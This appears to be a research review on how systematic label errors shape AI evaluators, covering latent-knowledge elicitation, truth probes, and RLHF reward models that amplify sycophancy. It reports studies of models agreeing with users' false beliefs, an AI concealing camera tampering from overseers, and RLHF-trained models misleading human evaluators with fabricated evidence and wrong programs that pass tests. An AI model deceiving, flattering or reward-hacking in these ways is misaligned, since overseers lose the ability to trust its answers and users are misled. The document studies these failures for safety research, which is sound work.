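The trained evaluator's score fell by 18 points from MATH to Omni-MATH, mostly because it found fewer mistakes. Much of the decline probably comes from the problems themselves, since GPT-4o started from almost the same score on MATH and fell by 10 points without that training. Harder problems also have longer solutions, so there are more places to look for the mistake. PRM800K's labels may well contain some errors, and lenient labels could also lead an evaluator to miss mistakes.

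Better evaluators have reduced the loss but not removed it. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists a later evaluator of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that scored 77.6 on MATH and 66.3 on Omni-MATH. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a small evaluator trained only on MATH beat a comparable one on both olympiad sets, although the other used a newer base model. In an older and broader test, *Generalization Analogies* (2023), reward models generalised remarkably well across "extreme" changes of task. All these models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and o1-mini's small decline suggests that stronger evaluators may lose less.

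Correct labels on easy problems also don't protect against a cue that first appears in the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tested a set of methods that included probes trained on easy statements, and found that adding a professor's opinion to maths problems lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

### A three-way control

To measure the harm done by systematic errors, a researcher would train three copies of an evaluator on the same easy items: one with correct labels, one with random label errors, and one with systematic label errors at the same rate. A fourth copy, trained on correct labels for hard items, would show what the evaluator could do without an easy-to-hard gap. The error rates in this table are invented.

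| Training labels | Errors on hard items | Increase | Likely cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hard items | 20% | – | – |
| Correct, easy items | 25% | 5 points | Training only on easy items |
| Random errors, easy items | 28% | 3 points | Less information in the labels |
| Systematic errors, easy items | 40% | 12 points | The pattern in the errors |

The test set must include hard items on which the mistaken rule gives the wrong answer, and its labels must come from a source that doesn't share the annotators' errors. It must also be large. With 262 hard problems, as in the MATH test, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect the 12-point increase but not the 3-point one.

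No published study seems to have compared random and systematic label errors at equal rates by training evaluators and testing them on harder items. Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at equal rates, but only on test items like the training ones. Hase and colleagues tested on hard items, but added only random errors to the labels. They assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. A simple classifier trained on easy science questions at university-entrance level did better than one trained on harder questions once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones.

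*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* contains the closest experiment with evaluators, a comparison of human labels with automatic ones. The automatic method scores a step by how often a language model reaches the right final answer when continuing from it, so it can label a flawed step as correct. Zheng and colleagues found that, as problems get harder, more of the solutions with the right final answer contain a mistake: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

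The evaluator trained on human labels was much better at finding mistakes than those trained on automatic labels, although it had less data. This suggests that errors in the automatic labels made the evaluators worse, but the two kinds of label covered different solutions, and no evaluator was trained on labels with random errors at the same error rate. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the pattern of errors from the effects of the number of errors and the training data.

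## Probes tested where truth and human belief differ

If people label only the items they can check, and label them all correctly, then a model that reports the truth and a model that predicts what people would say both fit the labels perfectly. The two models' answers differ only on harder items, where people are often wrong and there are no labels.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge honestly. A model's *latent knowledge* is information it uses in its calculations but that people can't get from its ordinary output.

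### The direct translator and the human simulator

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system picks actions that lead to favorable judgments. Many series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, even though the footage looks fine.

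An obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label the simple cases, and the developers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in the complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
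- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

| Situation | Diamond there? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Glare hides the diamond from the labeller | Yes | No | Yes | No |
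| Tampering that nobody can detect | No | None (would be yes) | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. Adding a case like the third row gives the human simulator a lower loss, because only the human simulator matches the mistaken label. A systematic error gives it this advantage even if the error affects only easy items, but a random slip doesn't, because nothing in the footage predicts it.

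Better labels help up to a point. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. The operator knows what happened even when a viewer would be fooled. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would fail this training, but one that imitates the best-informed person available would pass and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

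Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't estimate how often human simulators would arise. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that no strategy whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, developers train a model on weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers never observe the sunshine, so they can't reward answers for matching it. A model trained only on behavioural feedback may still be honest, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal activations.

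### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* takes the list h from one layer and computes

P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to labelled statements. Because a probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the activations already represent the answer in a fairly direct form.

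Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe trained on easy items has the same ambiguity as the reporter. It might detect the truth, the answer the model is about to give, or the answer most people would give. These usually agree on easy items, so a useful test needs items on which they differ.

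### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such items on purpose. They built 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with correct answers and with wrong answers generated by a rule. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the rule if it contained "Bob".

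| Question | Rule for Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is east of zero |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
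| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the premise imply or contradict the hypothesis? | Depends only on whether the hypothesis contains a negation word |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the author's first name is right |
| Is this result correct? (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring) | Yes if it equals the true result with the first digit raised by one |

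Several of these rules imitate human errors. The first rule reproduces the mistake people make about Philadelphia, and the negation rule comes from the habits Gururangan and colleagues found among annotators.

The researchers also ranked the items by difficulty. They counted smaller cities, books with fewer reviews and larger numbers as harder. For the three text datasets, they measured difficulty by the average loss of a family of language models. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

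In the main experiments, the researchers trained probes on correctly labelled prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. A probe would follow Bob's rule in the test if it had learned to read the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, with AUROC in place of accuracy and a floor in place of the supervisor's score. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels and tested with Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers with Bob's prompts and scored against the truth.

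| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy items to Bob's hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| CCS (no labels) | 66% | 54% |

*Logistic regression* is the standard way to fit the formula above. A *contrast pair* is two copies of a prompt, one ending in each possible answer, and the probe takes the activations from both as input. The *difference-in-means* method takes its weights from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

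Even in the hardest test, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. When the models gave Bob's wrong answers, their activations still represented the right ones in a form that a probe trained only on easy, truthful examples could detect.

Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on the kind of data it had trained on. Choosing the layer this way required no correct labels for Bob's prompts.

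CCS, short for contrast-consistent search, comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which argues that human evaluators will become unreliable judges if models learn to deceive them. CCS avoids the need for human labels by looking for a probe with a low value of

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two halves of a contrast pair. The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

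Since CCS needs no labels, it can train on hard items that nobody can label. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the items, its recovery on Bob's hard items fell from 54% to 15%. They concluded that CCS didn't benefit directly from being unsupervised. Its main strength was that it rarely followed the model's output when that output differed from the truth.

They also tried to detect when the model was unreliable, without working out the right answer. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy items, then measured how unusual the scores were on other items. This distinguished Bob's hard items from Alice's hard items with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged across datasets. Such a warning could be useful even if nobody can work out the correct answer.

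### Why a planted quirk is kinder than a misconception

A quirky model trains on both correct and wrong answers, and a name in the prompt determines which it should give. Representing both the truth and the rule behind the wrong answers therefore helps it fit the training data. When annotators share a misconception, the data has no second, correct set of labels, and nothing in the prompt marks the items they got wrong. Mallen and colleagues suggest that future experiments use more natural training data without such a marker.

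The experiment also assumes that the model tracks the truth wherever people can check its answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use another rule that gives correct answers on every item people can check, as the human simulator does. A probe trained on such a model's easy items might read that rule from the activations. Because the model uses the same rule on hard items, no change in its behaviour would reveal the problem.

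The probes were trained on correct labels, which people with a misconception couldn't supply. When the researchers instead trained probes on Bob's answers and tested them with Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to matching the model's output, which was now correct. A probe seems to keep following the rule in its own labels. This helps if the labels are right, but labels containing a misconception could produce a probe that repeats it.

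The light fine-tuning used on most of the models, which changes their weights only slightly, may also have helped. Full fine-tuning lowered the best probe's recovery from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. The capitals questions are the closest of the 12 datasets to a documented misconception, but their results are not very informative. The models had trouble learning Bob's wrong answers to these questions, so the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93).

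*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lying, did well on all of them, so the activations contained a usable signal, but it was hard to find with labels for only some types. Transfer between ordinary truth and sycophancy was better in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots.

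### Features more conspicuous than truth

A probe can track something other than truth even if the model has no planted quirk. The CCS loss is zero if the probe gives a probability of 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one, but it is also zero if the probe separates the answers by any other property that divides them neatly in two, such as which answer a professor prefers.

Canavan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, and whether easy labelled examples would help. They used Llama 3.1 8B without any chatbot training. For each school maths problem, the model had one correct and one incorrect solution, and each method had to identify the correct one. The researchers then added one of three features to a solution chosen at random, so the feature gave no information about which solution was right:

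- The prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- The solution contained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- The solution was in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most, by 10 points or more for most methods. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion is more *salient*, meaning more prominent in the model's representation of the text. This test resembles the one in which Burns and colleagues wrote the weak model's label into the prompt, but here no training label rewarded the model for agreeing with the opinion.

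They also used two datasets in which the competing features occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Civil Comments contains readers' comments on news articles, with labels for traits such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt stated which property to judge. The table shows which property each method's answers matched more closely.

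| Method | Asked about factual accuracy | Asked about sexual explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Political leaning | Explicitness |
| CCS | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Probe trained on number comparisons | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| CCS plus number comparisons | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
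| Combination of random probes | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Combination of PCA probes | Factual accuracy | Toxicity, or about equal |

In *bootstrapped prompting*, the model labels some examples, receives them with those labels in its next prompt, and labels them again. This repeats for several rounds. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations of contrast pairs differ most.

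The probe trained on number comparisons is the closest of these to the usual easy-to-hard approach. Its training statements only claimed that one number was larger than another, and all the labels were correct. It still followed political leaning when tested on the accuracy of political statements. Adding other sets of easy statements made little difference in a preliminary test on the maths problems. Here a model can extrapolate the wrong property from correct labels, because number comparisons include no examples where truth and political leaning conflict.

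Easy labels were more useful for detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, the number-comparison probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe doesn't use the unlabelled examples, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

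*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give these opinions intermediate scores, but every method's scores varied about as much for opinions as for maths solutions, or more. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

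### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining training without labels with training on easy examples, by adding the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard items to an ordinary loss on the number comparisons. They hoped that CCS would find properties that matter in the hard items, and that the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth.

The other remedy was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. The probes either had random weights or came from PCA. In one version, the researchers added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current combination on most items. In another, each probe's weight in the combination rose with its AUROC for number comparisons, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

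The combinations of PCA probes followed factual accuracy on LIAR but didn't overcome the preference for toxicity on Civil Comments, so neither remedy was reliable. Voting among probes, like voting among annotators, fails if most of them share an error. Weighting by easy items doesn't solve this if the wrong property is absent from those items.

These tests covered only models that answered without reasoning step by step, and they didn't include methods that fine-tune the whole model. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A stronger model might represent factual accuracy, people's opinions, or both more prominently.

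### Training without human labels on TruthfulQA

An earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues on common misconceptions was much more encouraging. It used *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat falsehoods found in human writing. *MechELK* (2026) gives its size as 817 questions in 38 categories. Wen and colleagues trained models to judge whether individual answers were correct, using labels the models had produced themselves.

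Their method looks for labels with a high score under the rule described earlier, which favours labels that predict one another. It searches as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and choose the label the model considers most likely, given the other labels.
3. If the labels now contain a contradiction, such as two different answers to one question both marked true, replace them with the consistent combination that scores best.
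4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls as the search continues.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, returning to earlier examples so that the model can revise their labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on different labels, with CCS for comparison. GSM8K is the set of maths problems that Canavan and colleagues also used, and Alpaca is the dataset of paired chatbot replies mentioned earlier.

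| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's correct answers | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| One person per pair | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| The model itself | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| None (CCS probe) | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the model's own labels worked nearly as well as the correct labels from the benchmark's answer key. This shows that a model can separate many misconceptions from the truth without human labels, but it doesn't measure how much damage a crowd's mistaken labels would have done, because only Alpaca provided a comparison with crowd labels.

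Even when the search started with every label wrong, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and the random errors did more harm. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that random errors are less harmful than systematic ones. A likely explanation is that the systematic errors were the model's own. It would probably have made many of them anyway, so repeating them in the labels did little harm, whereas random errors contradicted what it had already learned. The prompts in this comparison also contained too few examples for random errors to average out fully.

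TruthfulQA tests only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, because its builders needed correct answers for the key. Language models have probably been trained on many of those corrections. Labels based on a false belief that nobody has corrected could be as coherent as true labels, and the scoring rule would not obviously reject them. Llama may also have memorised the benchmark itself. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect its training data, but they note that the untrained model was right only about 60% of the time.

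Good human labels still worked better on some tasks. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude Sonnet 4 with 5,000 pairs of replies, human labels gave better results on average than the model's own labels. The difference was clearest on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time and most of the others were close to chance.

The 2026 tests make the TruthfulQA result look less general. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting rather than Wen and colleagues' method, but earlier work had found that bootstrapped prompting produced similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources. On LIAR, its labels followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Truth was apparently the most salient property that fitted the question on TruthfulQA, but not on LIAR. Dropping human labels removes the annotators'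 errors, but it also removes evidence about which property people want the model to judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their method gives people limited control over the resulting model and still needs human input, such as a description of the task.

A small set of reliable labels for hard items could expose the problem, but these methods are most attractive when no such labels exist. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a detector meant to find AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the detector had learned to track some other property, its developers might not find out until it failed badly.

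## Reward models trained on human preferences

Human labels show a model which property to judge, but they also reflect everything else that sways people's choices. Chatbot developers rely particularly on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on these choices, then train the chatbot (the *policy*) to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

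Developers usually fit the reward model's scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

The best-studied systematic error in these choices is a preference for replies that please the user, which teaches chatbots *sycophancy*. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user. It found that models represent the two separately, and that researchers can increase one with little effect on the other. Most of the experiments below measure agreement.

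### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human choices encourage this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices with

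P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α is the strength of that feature's effect. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. People also preferred truthful replies. With everything else equal, no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A bias of that size is easy to miss, because in 100 pairs of otherwise equal replies, people would choose the agreeable one about 56 times, which chance alone could easily produce.

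### Misconceptions of graded difficulty

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each misconception, a user stated the false belief and received either a persuasive reply that agreed or a truthful reply that disagreed.

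The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Five crowd workers also compared each falsehood with the explained correction, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. Collecting more choices from similar workers would therefore give a reward model its least accurate labels on the hardest misconceptions.

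The test behind these results was unusually severe, because the researchers instructed a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best. The workers didn't hold the false beliefs, so those who chose a falsehood were probably persuaded rather than flattered. The difficulty scale is also rough, because Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true. If these are concentrated in the harder levels, part of the apparent rise in errors isn't real.

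When the reward model chose from 4,096 replies by the model instructed to deceive, its top choice on the hardest misconceptions was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. So in about half of the cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

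The effect was mixed for ordinary replies. Using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies made two kinds of sycophancy less common, while some kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Training a policy can turn a modest preference into nearly uniform behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained policy gives reply y the probability

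π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original policy. A smaller β allows the policy to chase high scores harder.

Suppose raters compare two equally good replies and choose the more flattering one with probability σ(b), where σ is the logistic function and b measures how strongly they favor flattery. If b is 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices scores it 1 point higher. If both replies were equally likely before training, a policy optimized against this reward with a KL penalty of weight β will choose the flattering one with probability σ(b/β), which is 99.3% when β is 0.2.

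The middle row of the table uses a pull of 0.24, which corresponds to the 6-point effect in the preference data.

| Pull of flattery (b) | Raters choose flattery | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.2 | Policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random errors only) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.24 | 56% | 56% | 77% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

When β is 1 the policy copies the raters' bias, and when β is smaller it amplifies it.

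Random errors have no such effect because they don't consistently favour either reply. Suppose raters choose the better of two replies 90% of the time when they are careful, but decide a fifth of the comparisons by tossing a coin. They then choose the better reply 82% of the time, and its reward advantage falls from 2.2 to 1.5. With β at 0.2, the policy still chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. When data are limited, random errors can raise a few replies' scores by chance, and a strongly optimised policy may find those replies. More labels reduce that problem but don't correct the bias towards flattery.

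The result also depends on how often the policy flattered before training. When b = 1 and β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148. This raises a 1% rate of flattery to 60%, but a 0.01% rate to only 1.5%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point in general terms: a model that already answers confidently, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify.

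### The same pull on harder questions

On real questions the flattering reply is often worse, and raters may notice. Suppose being correct adds q to a reply's score and flattery adds 1. The reward model then prefers a flattering wrong reply to a plain correct one with probability σ(1 − q). On easy questions q is large because mistakes are obvious. On harder ones, a reward model may detect flattery equally well but recognise correct answers less reliably, so q shrinks. The values of q below are invented, and β is again 0.2.

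| Question | Value of being correct (q) | Reward model prefers flattering wrong reply | Trained policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 38% | 8% |
| Hard | 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| Impossible to check | 0 | 73% | 99.3% |

Training removes nearly all of the flattering wrong replies on easy questions but makes them the norm on hard ones, although raters' bias toward flattery is equally strong on both. The outcome depends on which reply wins more than half the comparisons, as with the majority threshold for image classifiers. A developer who tests the policy only on easy questions would see an improvement.

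The reward model could have learned this preference for flattery entirely from easy questions. Raters choose the more flattering of two correct replies 73% of the time, and those choices don't look like mistakes.

### Which reward models favour agreement

A real prompt has many possible replies, so any bias towards agreement has to be averaged over them. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, the sign of its average bias depends on the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over such pairs. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons without the reward favouring it on average. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction and weak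 optimisation reduces sycophancy. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few agreeing replies with unusually high ratings can reverse the result.

One test of reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. Publicly available reward models scored 64 generated replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

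They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. This supports the idea that the reward's bias determines the direction of change, and may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

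Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when people rate replies to their own prompts. Someone who holds a misconception may prefer the reply that repeats it, whereas an independent rater might not share the belief. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. However, the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

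Comparisons of models at different stages of training also suggest that the later stages contribute to sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models with only basic pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences.

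A sycophantic model can agree with a statement that it internally represents as false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey) studied 12 open models and found a small set of components that signal when a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement by itself and when a user presses it to agree. Switching these components off in one small model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy. Training can reduce sycophancy, which fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, although the components remained.

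### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

A biased reward could produce replies that fool the reward model but not people. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They used two tasks:

- In QuALITY, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.
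- In APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

For the questions, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as people agreed with one another (0.63).

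| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' accuracy before RLHF | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Evaluators' accuracy after RLHF | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

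Evaluators approved more answers, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the general reward, the models' accuracy fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The evaluators' accuracy fell in all three cases, even though they spent at least as much time on each answer as before.

On the reading questions, the trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests not used in training. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

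In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much these results reveal about ordinary RLHF. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. With the general reward, they first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. They then used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

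The change of model accounts for part of this. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still saw no reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting long texts is common. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

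The reading experiments therefore resemble the last row of the earlier table. A reward model that can't see the passage can't reward correctness, so it can only reward the quality of the argument. The results show that a policy trained this way can mislead real people. They are weak evidence about reward models that can check the facts, and the critics' rerun suggests that such models may cause much less of the problem.

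### Length and format

Reward models also learn to favour features of style, such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the replies people prefer in training datasets are longer on average than the ones they reject. Length is a shortcut in the sense used earlier because it is sometimes useful, as a longer reply may contain more information.

Separating length from quality requires replies that differ only in length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths questions, because a correct answer can be a single number or several paragraphs. The researchers had a language model expand correct answers to an average of 477 words, then compared the scores that reward models gave to the short and long versions. An older reward model scored the long versions higher, while some of the newest ones scored them lower. The test requires that length alone never make a reward model prefer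 a wrong answer to a correct one, though length may still affect its scores.

Format can have a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including a preference for replies with many paragraphs, measured by counting blank lines. Vague wording and jargon are harder to count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies to be vaguer, and then more precise at about the same length, so that length wouldn't affect the comparison.

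*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias can make others more important when a reward model relies on several related cues that each partly indicate quality. If developers penalise length, the policy may shift to agreement or a confident tone, which the paper identifies as the most likely replacements. The paper also lists many other biases in current reward models, including preferences for certain writing styles, extra blank space and invented supporting details.

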